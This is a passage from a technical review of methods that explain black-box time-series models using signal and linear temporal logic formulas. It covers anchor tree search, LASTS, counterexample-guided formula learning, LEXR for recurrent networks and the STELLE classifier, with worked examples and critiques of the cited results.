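3. Simulation: generate a batch of random variants, typically 256, and run the black box on each. If none of them satisfies the selected formula, delete it from the tree.
4. Back-propagation: for every formula on the path back to the root, count the new variants that satisfy it, and how many of those got the explained decision.

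The sum p̂ + ε is high for formulas that look precise and for formulas with few samples, so the program tests both kinds. Chiu reports better results with a refined version of ε that is at most half as large as the original.

Once ε is small enough for the leading child, the program moves to the child with the highest p̂ − ε, which becomes the new root. This rule favours formulas whose precision has been well tested. Later batches are larger, because fewer variants satisfy a longer formula. The program stops moving when the root's estimated precision reaches τ or its formula has the maximum number of primitives, usually four. If the formula reaches that limit first, the program returns the best formula found, with its estimated precision.

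An anchor found this way may be stricter than necessary. The program therefore finishes by climbing back up the tree, replacing the primitive it added last with weaker and weaker ones as long as the estimated precision stays at or above τ. Every signal that satisfies the stronger formula also satisfies the weaker one, so each step keeps or widens the coverage, and the program doesn't need to estimate it. As the thesis describes the procedure, the program loosens no other primitive.

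The original anchors method adds conditions greedily, one at a time. Chiu argues that a tree search is more efficient because it looks several moves ahead. But looking ahead helps less here than in Go, where simulating a game from a later position gives information about the moves that led there. This program draws every batch from the same perturbation distribution, whichever formula it is testing, so a formula's score converges to its own precision, however good its extensions are. Apart from sampling error, the program still chooses the primitive that immediately gives the highest precision.

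That choice can be a bad one. In the earlier example of a machine that is faulty when exactly one of its two valves opens, suppose only valve 1 opened in the fault being explained. The anchor is then "valve 1 opens AND valve 2 stays closed". Each half alone has a precision of 50%, no better than the root, so the program would first add an irrelevant primitive if one happened to reach 51%. The tree saves some work because signals sampled while testing long formulas also improve the estimates for the shorter formulas above them.

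### A thermostat with a known rule

Chiu illustrates the search with a thermostat that turns itself off if the temperature was above 20 °C in either of the last two samples, taken one second apart. The signal to be explained is 19 °C, then 21 °C, and the decision is "off". The program can run the thermostat but has no access to its rule.

In the first batch, 170 of 256 random signals turned the thermostat off. Every signal satisfies the root, so the root's estimated precision is 170/256 = 66.41%.

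The program tests each of the eight candidates on one batch. In the first of these batches, 252 signals satisfied the candidate, and 166 of them turned the thermostat off, a precision of 65.87%. The four signals that did not satisfy the candidate left the thermostat on. Back-propagation therefore raised the root's count to 336 of 512. The thesis gives the candidate in this batch as F[0,1](x > 20), which must be a mistake. That formula is the thermostat's own rule, so every signal that satisfies it turns the thermostat off, and the thesis later gives its precision as 100%. A candidate with a much lower threshold would fit the count of 166 in 252.

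After all eight batches, two candidates have a precision of 100%. F[0,1](x > 20) requires a temperature above 20 °C at either sample, and F[1,1](x > 20) requires it at the later one. Suppose 170 sampled signals satisfied F[0,1](x > 20) and 108 satisfied F[1,1](x > 20). The root has 9 × 256 = 2,304 samples, so the values of ε are

√(2 ln 2304 / 170) ≈ 0.30 and √(2 ln 2304 / 108) ≈ 0.38.

The sum p̂ + ε is 1.30 for F[0,1](x > 20) and 1.38 for F[1,1](x > 20), so the next roll-out goes to F[1,1](x > 20), which has fewer samples. The difference p̂ − ε is 0.70 for F[0,1](x > 20) and 0.62 for F[1,1](x > 20), so the program would choose F[0,1](x > 20) if it had to move now.

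In Chiu's example, the program moves to F[0,1](x > 20) after 15 roll-outs. The only weaker formula above it is the root, which is not precise enough, so the search ends with "the temperature is above 20 °C at some moment in the window". If the program had moved to F[1,1](x > 20) instead, it would have climbed to the same formula, because a temperature above 20 °C at the later sample implies one above 20 °C at some moment. The final formula's coverage equals the share of all signals that turn the thermostat off, about 66%.

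### Recovering five alarm rules

The next test also has known answers. Chiu simulated a car with an automatic gearbox and five alarms, each of which goes off when a drive violates a different requirement. For each alarm, the program received one drive that triggered it and had to explain why the alarm went off. The target precision was 100%, and random throttle settings provided the variants.

| The alarm goes off if | Anchor found | Candidates | Time |
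|---|---|---|---|
| The engine reaches 4,750 rpm in the first 10 s | F[0,10](engine > 4750) | 7,680 | 36 min |
| The car reaches 120 mph in the first 20 s | F[0,20](speed > 120) | 4,851 | 22 min |
| The engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, but the car reaches 35 mph in the first 4 s | G[2,30](engine < 3000) ∧ F[0,4](speed > 35) | 4,096 | 2 h 20 min |
| The same, but 50 mph in the first 8 s | G[0,30](engine < 3000) ∧ F[0,8](speed > 50) | 4,096 | 3 h 1 min |
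| The same, but 65 mph in the first 20 s | G[0,30](engine < 3000) ∧ F[0,20](speed > 65) | 4,096 | 6 h 57 min |

Four anchors match their alarm rules, apart from the difference between reaching a limit and exceeding it. The anchor for the 35 mph alarm starts checking the engine at second 2 instead of second 0. Its result differs from the alarm's only if the engine goes above 3,000 rpm in the first two seconds, then stays below that level until second 30, and the car reaches 35 mph by second 4. Chiu suggests that the engine can't reach 3,000 rpm so early, since every drive starts from a standstill in first gear.

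The sampling may make the two formulas even harder to tell apart. All the times in the results for this alarm are even, and the number of candidates fits 16 samples taken two seconds apart. The formulas would then differ only at time 0, when the car isn't moving. The climb also wouldn't correct the starting time, because it only moves towards weaker formulas, and G[0,30](engine < 3000) implies G[2,30](engine < 3000).

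The same alarm shows why the climb is necessary. The first move produced G[2,30](engine < 3000), with a precision of 36%. The second move added G[4,26](speed > 35), which raised the precision to 100%. This formula was already an anchor, but it required the car to stay above 35 mph for 22 seconds, which the alarm does not. The climb shortened the interval to seconds 4 to 18, then 4 to 16, then 4 to 8, and then to second 4 alone. It then changed the condition to "at some moment from second 2 to 4", and finally widened that range to seconds 0 to 4. Precision was 100% both before and after the climb, so precision alone could not have identified the alarm's rule.

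This is good evidence that the search works when the right formula is among those it can build. In this test it always is, because the rules consist of simple primitives and all their thresholds are on the program's grid. For the first alarm, the engine-speed thresholds on the grid are 250 rpm apart and include 4,750. If the real limit were 4,800, an anchor with a threshold of 4,750 would include some drives that don't trigger the alarm. A threshold of 5,000 would be precise but would miss every drive that peaks between 4,800 and 5,000.

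### Explaining a gear change

In a further experiment, the black box is the gearbox controller itself. The simulated driver accelerates for 12 seconds while easing the throttle from 60% to 40%, and the gearbox shifts up through the gears to fourth. The driver then floors the throttle to overtake, and the gearbox shifts down to third. The program has to explain the choice of third gear using the throttle, engine speed and road speed from the previous four seconds. To generate variants, it repeats the drive from a standstill with a new random throttle setting every second.

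With 450 candidates and a target of 99%, the search went as follows.

| Stage | Formula | Precision | Roll-outs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | F[−1,−1](throttle > 0.9) | 91.18% | 2,376 | 3 min |
| Move 2 | the same ∧ G[−4,−2](speed > 45) | 95.63% | 5,790 | 14 min |
| Move 3 | the same ∧ F[−4,−1](speed < 65) | 99.99% | 15,912 | 57 min |
| After the climb | as in move 3, with 70 in place of 65 | 99.41% | not given | not given |

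The negative times count back from the gear change. The final anchor is true when the throttle was more than 90% open one second before the change, the car was above 45 mph from four to two seconds before it, and the car was below 70 mph at some moment in the four seconds before it.

Chiu compares the anchor with the controller's actual shift schedule. Below 45 mph, the gearbox would have gone straight down to second gear, and above 70 mph it would have stayed in fourth. Both of the anchor's speed limits are therefore roughly right. The speed thresholds are 5 mph apart, so the limits can't be more precise than that.

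The final step of the climb produced a formula that applies to more drives, but it raised the share of exceptions from 0.01% to 0.59%. Some of the exceptions are probably cars close to the 70 mph limit. A car that goes from 69 to 73 mph in the last four seconds satisfies the anchor because it was below 70 mph at some moment, but by the time of the gear change it is fast enough to stay in fourth.

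The estimate of 99.41% is also less certain than it looks. The program treats a formula as an anchor if its estimated precision reaches the target, without subtracting the margin ε. It was set to accept an ε of up to 0.75 percentage points before a move, which is larger than the gap between 99.41% and 99%. Running the finished formula on a few thousand new drives that satisfy it would give a better estimate.

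### Explaining advice from a neural network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original version looks up each situation in a table of several gigabytes. Julian and colleagues trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Each network has 300 neurons and receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict".

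In Chiu's simulation, the aircraft with ACAS Xu flies at 300 metres per second. A second aircraft, flying at 100 metres per second, starts 5 kilometres away, ahead and to the left. ACAS Xu advises a strong right turn for ten seconds, then a weak right turn, and later "clear of conflict". The program has to explain the change from strong to weak. Variants of this encounter start with a random distance from 2 to 8 kilometres and random angles, but the two speeds stay the same.

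The search had 448 candidates and a target of 98%. After ten minutes, it found F[−4,−2](θ > 1.57), with a precision of 91.23%, where θ is the direction of the other aircraft relative to the nose. The value 1.57 is a right angle in radians, so the other aircraft was behind the left wing at some moment from four to two seconds earlier. After four hours, a second move gave the anchor

F[−4,−2](θ > 1.57) ∧ F[−4,−1](distance > 3500),

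with an estimated precision of 100%. The distance also had to be more than 3,500 metres at some moment in the last four seconds. The thesis lists distance thresholds only at multiples of 1,000 metres, so either that list or the 3,500 is a misprint.

Chiu describes the anchor as an intuitive account of when the network treats the danger as reduced. It makes sense that the advice becomes milder once the other aircraft is behind and far enough away. However, the formula can't be the network's criterion, because at each step a network receives only the current distance, angles and speeds. Earlier values can affect its output only through the previous advice, which determines which of the 45 networks runs. The anchor is precise because aircraft move smoothly, so their positions a few seconds ago are a good guide to where they are now.

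The formula is also true later in the same flight, when the system advises "clear of conflict". The faster aircraft keeps pulling away, so the other one stays behind it and the distance grows well beyond 3,500 metres, which satisfies both conditions. The 100% precision applies to the moment of decision in the simulated variants. It does not mean that the system recommends a weak right turn whenever the formula is true.

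The search also took more than 8.5 million simulated encounters, from 33,325 roll-outs with at least 256 signals each. For a search this small, generating a large data set in advance would probably have taken fewer encounters, although Chiu argues that it would be too inefficient. The 448 candidates form only 100,128 pairs. By the union bound from earlier, if a pair has no exceptions among 725 signals that satisfy it, its precision is at least 98% at 95% confidence, even after a search through all the pairs. For pairs with a coverage of 3% or more, about 25,000 encounters would be enough, because the program can use the same encounters to test every pair. Tree search is more useful when formulas have four or more primitives, since there are then billions of combinations.

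### What an anchor leaves open

Precision and coverage are both probabilities under the perturbation distribution, so changing that distribution can turn a good anchor into a bad one. Suppose F[0,10](engine > 4500) is the proposed explanation for the 4,750 rpm alarm. If the variants are drives with hard acceleration, 500 out of 1,000 might pass 4,500 rpm and 495 of those might also pass 4,750, which gives a precision of 99%. With the same alarm but gentler driving, perhaps 100 would pass 4,500 and 40 of those would pass 4,750, which gives a precision of 40%.

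Chiu writes that the distribution of variants is hard to choose. If all the variants are too close to the explained signal, nearly every candidate has a precision near 100%, and the search can't use precision to choose between them. If the variants differ too much, the black box rarely repeats the decision, and collecting enough useful samples takes a long time. The case studies use simple random changes, and Chiu leaves the effect of this choice to future work. In the alarm tests, the throttle range depends on the rule: any setting for the 4,750 rpm alarm, 70% to 100% for the 120 mph alarm, and within 40 percentage points of the original for the other three. In the aircraft tests, no variant changes either aircraft's speed, so the anchor is untested for a faster intruder.

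Coverage is harder to judge because Chiu reports precision, roll-outs and running times for the anchors but not coverage. The program deletes formulas that none of the 256 signals in a batch satisfy. A formula with 3% coverage has less than a 0.1% chance of deletion, but the thesis wrongly concludes from this that the formulas left in the tree almost certainly have at least 3% coverage. Narrower formulas can also survive. If a formula has 0.5% coverage, the chance that at least one of the 256 signals satisfies it is 1 − 0.995^256, or about 72%.

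Coverage also falls when the black box responds to a pattern that the available primitives can't express. Suppose a model outputs "fault" whenever two consecutive samples are above 20, and in the explained signal these are samples 3 and 4. The program can then find G[3,4](x > 20), with 100% precision. But this formula fixes the times, so it misses every signal in which the two high samples come earlier or later. The nested formula F[0,8]G[0,1](x > 20) would cover them all. Chiu defines nested primitives but leaves them out of the experiments because their extra parameters would slow the search.

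The lack of OR matters less when explaining one decision. If an alarm goes off when either the engine or the car is too fast, an anchor for one alarm can name whichever condition applied. Finding everything that sets off the alarm would require anchors for several decisions, each from a separate search that may take hours. The reader would also have to work out how to combine the anchors, since each has its own perturbation distribution.

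### Explaining a decision by its shapes

Some classifiers respond to the shape of a signal, which thresholds describe poorly. *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer* (Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) presents LASTS, which also explains single decisions of a black box but states its rules in terms of short characteristic stretches of signal. The method has five main steps:

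1. Compress the explained signal to a few numbers with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress signals and reconstruct them.
2. Search near these numbers for the closest point whose reconstructed signal gets a different answer from the black box.
3. Generate 500 points around that one, turn them back into signals, and run the black box on each.
4. Find short stretches whose presence or absence best separates the signals with the explained answer from the rest.
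5. Train a small decision tree on these stretches and read off two rules, one for the explained answer and one for what would have to change to get a different answer.

In one example, the autoencoder compresses an artificial signal of 128 samples to two numbers. The black box classifies the signal as a "bell", and the rule explaining this is that the signal contains a particular rising stretch. Spinnato, Guidotti and Monreale give a medical example in which a black box classifies a heartbeat as normal. The explanation highlights a V-shaped dip near the end of the recording, which distinguishes normal from abnormal heartbeats. An STL formula could express such a dip only as a series of thresholds and time windows, while LASTS can show the shape on a plot. The formula is clearer for a limit such as 4,750 rpm.

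Spinnato and colleagues generate variants with the autoencoder because, they warn, changing a time series directly often produces unrealistic signals. Chiu changes the throttle or the starting positions and lets a simulator compute the signals, so every variant is possible within the simulation. That requires a simulator, while LASTS needs only enough recordings to train the autoencoder. However, the autoencoder smooths out fine detail, so the variants may lack detail that the black box responds to. On 15 data sets, one classifier classified the original and reconstructed signals the same way in 91% to 100% of cases.

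Spinnato and colleagues compare versions of LASTS on four data sets and two classifiers. The best version has a fidelity of 98% to 100%, and a single decision tree that describes the whole classifier with the same kind of stretches has 78% to 97%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because each LASTS tree is tested only on the signal it explains, while the single tree has to classify all the test signals. A LASTS tree that always gave the classifier's answer for the explained signal, whatever the input, would score 100%.

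*MASCOTS* (Płudowski, Spinnato and colleagues, 2025) explains a black box's individual decisions through counterfactuals, which are changed inputs that would get a different answer, and expresses the changes in symbols. *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* (2025) does use STL formulas to explain individual predictions, but the formulas come from a new classifier designed to produce them, not from queries to an existing black box.

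## Fitting one formula to a whole system

Unlike an anchor, a formula that describes a whole system has to match the system's answer on every signal, whether the signal satisfies the formula or not. One way to find such a formula is a loop:

1. Choose a rule for generating signals, and generate some.
2. Run the system on each signal and use its answer as the label.
3. Learn a formula from the labelled signals.
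4. Search for a counterexample, which is a signal on which the formula and the system disagree.
5. Add the counterexample to the data, labelled with the system's answer, and return to step 3.
6. When the search finds no more counterexamples, generate fresh signals and measure the fidelity on those.

The signals collected in the earlier steps are unsuitable for step 6, because the formula was fitted to them and they contain unusually many hard cases.

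Suppose a system reports a fault whenever the temperature goes above 80 in the first ten seconds, and the first signals peak at 60 or 90. A learner that puts its threshold halfway between the highest peak without a fault and the lowest peak with one returns F[0,10](T > 75). A signal that peaks at 78 satisfies this formula but causes no fault, and adding it moves the threshold to 84. A signal that peaks at 82 then causes a fault but violates the formula, and adding it moves the threshold to 80. A search that looked only for signals that satisfy the formula but cause no fault would have stopped at 84.

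### Describing the inputs a simulated system can handle

In *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020) run a loop of this kind on simulated machines. Each machine has a requirement on its output, such as a limit on engine speed. An input signal is "good" if the output it produces meets the requirement and "bad" otherwise. They aim to find an environment assumption, which is an STL formula about the input alone that guarantees the output will meet the requirement.

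The program tries templates from shortest to longest. For each one, it tests between four and ten settings of the blanks on a grid, and a decision tree then adjusts the thresholds. If the resulting formula is accurate enough, a second program called a falsifier looks for an input that satisfies the formula but produces a bad output. It does this by minimising

(1 + v)^(2k) − 1 + r,

where v is the amount by which the input violates the formula (zero if it satisfies it), r is the robustness of the output requirement, and k is a positive whole number. For inputs that satisfy the formula, the cost is just r, and a negative value means a counterexample. With k = 5, violating the formula by 1 adds 1,023 to the cost, which keeps the search away from such inputs. Violating it by 0.01 adds only about 0.1, so the program still has to check that the input it ends up with really satisfies the formula.

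If the falsifier finds a counterexample, the program adds it to the bad inputs and resumes the search. If the falsifier finds none within a set number of simulations, the program returns the formula.

| System | Requirement on the output | Formula for good inputs | Agreement, training / test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator with inputs u₁ and u₂ | Stays between −1 and 1 | G[0,20](u₁ < 0 ⇒ G[0,5](u₂ ≥ 0)) | 100% / 100% | 101 min |
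| Automatic gearbox | Engine at most 4,500 rpm, car at most 120 mph | G[240,480](throttle < 40.43) | 100% / 98% | 28 s |
| Engine fuel controller | Air-to-fuel ratio within 10% of its normal value | G[0,100](throttle < 61.17) | 100% / 100% | 13 s |

The simulated system produces the labels, so a formula's accuracy on them also measures its fidelity to the system. The 98% for the gearbox means that the formula and the system disagree on about six of the 300 test signals. These figures are slightly too high, because the program uses accuracy on the test signals to decide whether to accept a template.

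The fuel controller switches to a "power mode" when the throttle opens far enough, and in that mode the ratio is allowed to leave its normal range. The formula, learned from inputs and outputs alone, gives a numerical threshold for that switch.

The falsifier looks only for harmful inputs that the formula allows. That is enough for an engineer who wants a guarantee and doesn't much mind if the formula also rules out some harmless inputs. But a formula that is never true would also pass the falsifier, and only the accuracy threshold excludes it. Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, treat this as a trade-off between soundness and informativeness, and let the user favour either. A description of the system's behaviour must be both sound and informative, so the search for counterexamples must also cover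 harmless inputs that the formula rules out.

### When the generated signals miss a region

Mohammadinejad and colleagues built the oscillator themselves, so they know its true rule. If u₂ falls below zero within three seconds of u₁ doing so, the oscillator's output swings between −5 and 5. Otherwise it stays between −1 and 1. The learned formula has a window of five seconds instead of three.

If u₁ dips below zero for a moment at second 10 and u₂ dips at second 14, the gap is four seconds, so the output stays within its limits, but the formula is false. Mohammadinejad and colleagues suggest that the training signals contained no gaps between three and five seconds long. The test signals evidently contained none either, since the formula matched the system's behavior on all of them. The falsifier couldn't have found such a signal however many simulations it ran, because it searches only inputs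 that satisfy the formula.

More signals might not have been enough to correct the window. The decision tree can shift thresholds but not times, so if the grid had no setting of three seconds, the program could not have learned it. Changing the 5 to a 3 by hand would still leave a mismatch. If u₁ falls below zero at second 1 and stays there until second 10, and u₂ first falls below zero at second 8, the two falls are seven seconds apart and the output stays small. The formula is false for these signals at any window length, because it checks u₂ at every moment when u₁ is negative rather than only right after u₁ falls.

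The gearbox formula probably makes the more dangerous kind of error. It puts no limit on the throttle before time 240, so a driver can start at full throttle, ease off just before then, and still satisfy it. In Chiu's simulated car, the engine could pass 4,750 rpm within ten seconds. A falsifier that can vary the early throttle should quickly find a drive that satisfies the formula but passes that speed, but Mohammadinejad and colleagues mention using the counterexample step only for the oscillator.

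### Formulas for trained recurrent networks

The most direct test of the loop on trained neural networks uses linear temporal logic and sequences of letters instead of STL and signals. In *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, Ghosh and Neider (2020) trained six recurrent networks, which read a sequence one letter at a time and then accept or reject it. Their program, LEXR, treats each network as a black box. A solver finds the smallest formula that fits all the counterexamples so far, and a verifier compares that formula with the network on random sequences.

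In round i, the verifier draws

(i × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

new sequences, rounded up. With ε and δ both at 0.05, that is 74 in the first round, 88 in the second and 199 in the tenth. The number has to grow because every round gives a bad formula another chance to pass. A formula that disagrees with the network on at least 5% of sequences passes round i with probability at most 0.05/2^i, and these probabilities add up to less than 0.05 however many rounds there are. If LEXR stops by itself, its formula therefore has a fidelity above 95%, with 95% confidence. There is no need to count candidate formulas, as in the union bound, because each formula faces sequences that played no part in choosing it.

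Users can also restrict the question to part of the input space, such as sequences that contain the letter c. The formula must then be true of exactly the sequences that meet the restriction and that the network accepts. Ghosh and Neider measured agreement between the formula and the network on a separate test set. They call this accuracy, but this report calls it fidelity. The table gives averages over 250 runs, with X for NEXT and U for UNTIL.

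| Network trained to accept | Restriction | Typical formula | Size | Fidelity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences containing a | none | F a | 2 | 100% | 3 s |
| Sequences containing a | contains b | F a ∧ F b | 5 | 100% | 13 s |
| Sequences containing ab | none | F(a ∧ X b) | 5 | 100% | 16 s |
| Sequences containing ab | contains c | F(X b) ∧ (a U ¬X b) | 6.9 | 56.9% | over 400 s |

In the last row, the expected formula is F c ∧ F(a ∧ X b), which has size 8. The search ran out of time just before reaching it and returned a formula that leaves out c. Fidelity is barely better than chance at size 7 and would presumably jump to 100% at size 8. An older method that extracts a finite automaton (a diagram of states and transitions) reached 99% on the same question, but its automata had 44 states on average.

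Another of the networks shows how a formula can reveal what a model has learned. Ghosh and Neider trained it on the rule that every a must be followed immediately by b, and it classified all its test sequences correctly. LEXR nevertheless rejected the formula for that rule, G(a ⇒ X b), after finding a sequence beginning "abcabac" that the network accepts although its third a is followed by c. It returned a different formula instead:

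G((X(c U b)) U (b ∨ c)).

This formula simplifies to the rule that after every a, the next letter other than c must be b. So the network apparently ignores any c's between an a and its b. The formula for the intended rule would have had perfect accuracy on the test set without revealing this error.

### When the logic cannot state the rule

A fourth network learned to recognise balanced parentheses. Checking balance requires counting how many parentheses are open, and no formula in linear temporal logic can do that for sequences of unlimited depth. Ghosh and Neider used LEXR to answer twelve questions about this network. LEXR reached 100% fidelity on nine. On the other three it always ran out of time, and its fidelity averaged 54%.

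The nine successes are less impressive than they sound. For nine of the twelve restrictions, the correct formula requires no counting. For example, no sequence that starts with a closing parenthesis is balanced, so the correct formula is "false". For the other three, including the question with no restriction, the formula has to match opening and closing parentheses. LEXR also failed on three, which suggests that it succeeded only where it didn't have to describe the rule the network was trained on.

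The loop never ends if no formula matches the network closely enough. LEXR's users then have to stop it and take the latest formula, which does not have the guarantee.

STL has its own limits. An atom depends on only one sample at a time, so it can't express an average. Suppose a classifier outputs "high" when the average of two samples is above 20, and each sample is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40. The best formula with a single threshold for each sample is G[0,1](x > 13.3), with a fidelity of 83%. On the signal 30, 12, the average is 21 and the classifier outputs "high", but the formula is false.

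A longer formula can reach higher fidelity by listing alternatives, each with one threshold for the first sample and another for the second. The best formula with k alternatives has a fidelity of 1 − 1/(4k + 2). Two alternatives give 90% and five give 95%, but 99% takes 25 alternatives, with 50 atoms in total. A reader would probably not recognise an average in that list.

Giving the search a richer set of atoms can solve this. If someone adds the average as an extra channel, the single atom "average > 20" matches the classifier exactly. Gaaloul and colleagues take a related approach, in which the learned assumptions can contain arithmetic expressions over several variables. They tested it on benchmark models from Lockheed Martin and part of a satellite control system. But someone has to guess which kinds of expression the system might depend on, and each addition enlarges the search.

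### Learned controllers and vehicles

Few studies measure how faithfully a global STL formula describes a trained model, and none seem to do so for anomaly detectors. Studies of learned controllers usually measure something else, partly because a controller outputs actions rather than a yes or no.

Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023) come closest to comparing explanations with the model itself in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*. A policy is the rule by which a controller chooses actions, and reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error. Their candidate explanations are linear temporal logic formulas with two parts, a task to complete eventually and constraints to respect always. For each candidate, they train a new policy to satisfy the formula and compare its action probabilities with those of the original policy. The search moves to a slightly different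 formula if that formula gives a better match, and stops when no neighbouring formula does.

This comparison checks whether pursuing the stated goal would produce the observed behaviour, a stricter test than whether the formula is true of some recordings. It also takes a lot of computation, because every candidate formula needs its own trained policy. If two different goals call for the same actions in every sampled state, the comparison can't distinguish them.

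Other studies use formulas to tell groups of behaviours apart. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) separates desirable from undesirable strategies found by reinforcement learning. *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) groups simulated near mid-air collisions and explains each group with temporal logic. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) searches for STL expressions that describe likely failures of a simulated self-driving car at a left turn and a pedestrian crossing. Its method found more failures, and more likely ones, than a standard sampling method. This result is useful for testing but doesn't show what share of all failures the expressions cover.

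*L2GTX* (2026) reports global faithfulness for two kinds of neural time-series classifier. Its explanations are lists of events, such as rising trends and local peaks, rather than STL formulas. Merging similar events into a shorter summary left the faithfulness scores stable or improved them. However, the score is based on the fidelity of simple models fitted around individual signals, so it doesn't directly measure how well the summary predicts the classifier's answers to new signals.

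In *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2025) learn weighted STL formulas from two labelled sets of trajectories. They judge each formula by its classification accuracy, how few atoms and ORs it has, and how similar it stays when they repeat the training. None of these measures compares the formula with the policy's choice of actions.

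Before training, their method also discards atoms that behave alike in both sets. It computes the shares of trajectories in which each atom is always, sometimes or never true, and drops the atom if these shares are similar in the two sets. Suppose every trajectory in both sets avoids an obstacle. The atom for keeping a safe distance is then always true, so the filter removes it, and the final formula can't include it even if avoiding the obstacle is most of what the policy does. The 2023 paper warned more generally that formulas learned by separating two sets of trajectories depend strongly on how the sets were generated.

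## Classifiers that reason with a fixed set of formulas

The searches for a whole-system formula start from an existing classifier or controller. Researchers at the University of Trieste instead generate a large set of STL formulas first, then train a neural network to classify each signal by how it relates to them. Each answer is explained by the few formulas that contributed most to it.

*ECATS* (Ferfoglia, Saveri and colleagues, 2024) presented a first version, which detects anomalies in signals with one channel. It uses cross-attention, a network component that gives each formula a weight depending on the signal, and the formulas with the largest weights form the explanation. On 200 recordings from a train's cruise control, its accuracy averaged 96.5% over five training runs. The formula for anomalous recordings was ¬G[0,24](x ≤ 28.7), which means that x goes above 28.7 at some moment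 in the first 24 time units. The network may not have used that threshold, because after training the program shifts a formula's threshold until the formula is true of one class and false of the other. The program also adds NOT if the formula is false of the signals it should describe.

Ferfoglia and colleagues designed the successor, STELLE, to give both local and global explanations. It handles several channels and any number of classes.

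### How STELLE computes a class

The program builds formulas from templates with at most five nodes, counting each atom and each operator as one node. Each formula uses a single channel. The program fills in thresholds and times from a grid and computes each formula's robustness on a collection of reference signals.

Many of these formulas behave almost identically, so the program compares their robustness values. Suppose formula φ has robustness 1, −2 and 3 on three reference signals, and formula ψ has 2, −1 and 2. The products 2, 2 and 6 add up to 10. Dividing by the Euclidean norms of the two lists, √14 and √9, gives a cosine similarity of 0.89. The program keeps both, because it discards a candidate only if the similarity reaches 0.99, in which case it prefers the simpler formula. It continues until it has 500 formulas per channel, or 1,000 if there is only one channel.

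A kernel is a function that measures how similar two objects are. In 2022, Bortolussi and colleagues proposed a kernel for STL formulas that multiplies the robustness values of two formulas on each of many random signals and averages the products. In the example, the kernel value of φ and ψ is 10/3 ≈ 3.3. The kernel value of φ and ¬φ is −14/3 ≈ −4.7, because their robustness values have opposite signs on every signal. The random signals consist of short straight segments with a 10% chance of changing direction at each step, so simple shapes are the most common.

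STELLE extends this kernel to compare a signal with a formula. It replaces one formula's robustness with a number that depends on how far each random signal is from the given signal. Ferfoglia's doctoral thesis on STELLE, *Interpretable Time Series Classification via Temporal Logic Embeddings*, gives the number of random signals as 5,000.

The published equation for this number is probably wrong. It uses the squared distance divided by a learned constant ε, so distant signals count the most. A short precursor from 2025, *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics*, instead uses 2e^(−d/ε) − 1, where d is the squared distance, which falls from 1 for an identical signal towards −1 for distant ones. Suppose three random signals have squared distances of 0.1, 3 and 5 from the given signal, a formula has robustness 2, −1 and −1 on them, and ε is 1. The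 precursor's equation gives 1.17, which is positive because the formula is true of the nearby signal and false of the distant ones. The later equation gives −2.6. The thesis also divides by the square root of the value at distance zero, which would mean dividing by zero with the later equation. The program therefore presumably uses a version that decreases with distance.

Even then, the kernel value does not show whether the signal itself satisfies the formula. A recording that is flat except for one sharp spike satisfies F[15,25](x > 2) if the spike rises above 2 between times 15 and 25, but the kernel value would be low if the nearest random signals have no such spike.

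Computing kernels is slow because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of formulas. In *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces*, Candussio, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used 3.3 million formulas to train a Transformer, the type of network used in large language models, to predict the similarity of two formulas from their text. The cosine similarity between its predictions and the kernel's values was above 0.9. That alone is a weak test, because a network that gave every pair the same similarity would score 0.87 if the kernel's values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A separate measure of how widely the network spreads the formulas rules out this extreme case.

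Candussio and colleagues also aim to turn the network's vectors back into formulas, which the kernel does not allow directly. A classifier could then search for new formulas instead of choosing from a fixed list. However, their network compares formulas with each other, not with a classifier's answers. If STELLE used this network, the number representing each formula would involve another approximation.

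The kernel values are one of two ingredients in STELLE's calculation. The other is a score for each formula and class, based on the formula's actual robustness on the signal:

score for class k = |ρ − μ| / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the formula's robustness on training signals from the competing classes. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) In the thesis's example, F[15,25](x > 2) has a mean robustness of 0.7 in class 0 and −0.6 in class 1, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. A signal with robustness 0.8 scores |0.8 + 0.6| / 0.2 = 7 for class 0 and |0.8 − 0.7| / 0.1 = 1 for class 1. The high score for class 0 means that the signal would be very unusual in class 1.

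The absolute value removes the direction of the difference. A signal with robustness −2 also scores 7 for class 0, although it violates the formula and looks nothing like class 0. A reader who sees only the class 0 score can't tell the two signals apart, but the network can, because the second signal scores 27 for class 1.

STELLE standardises the kernel values, divides them by a learned constant and multiplies them by the class scores. It then applies the function z/(1 + |z|) to each product z, which keeps the result between −1 and 1, and passes the results to an ordinary neural network. Ferfoglia describes this final network as deliberately small so that people can trace its calculation, but with four channels and six classes, there are 2,000 formulas and the network has 12,000 inputs.

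### From the network's inputs to a printed formula

STELLE identifies which formulas mattered using Integrated Gradients, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs. The method averages the slope of the output with respect to each input along a straight line from a baseline of all zeros to the actual inputs. It then multiplies each average by that input's actual value.

The averaging is useful when a function levels off. At z = 7, the function z/(1 + |z|) has a slope of 1/64, so slope times input gives 0.11. Integrated Gradients gives 0.875, which is the function's whole change between 0 and 7.

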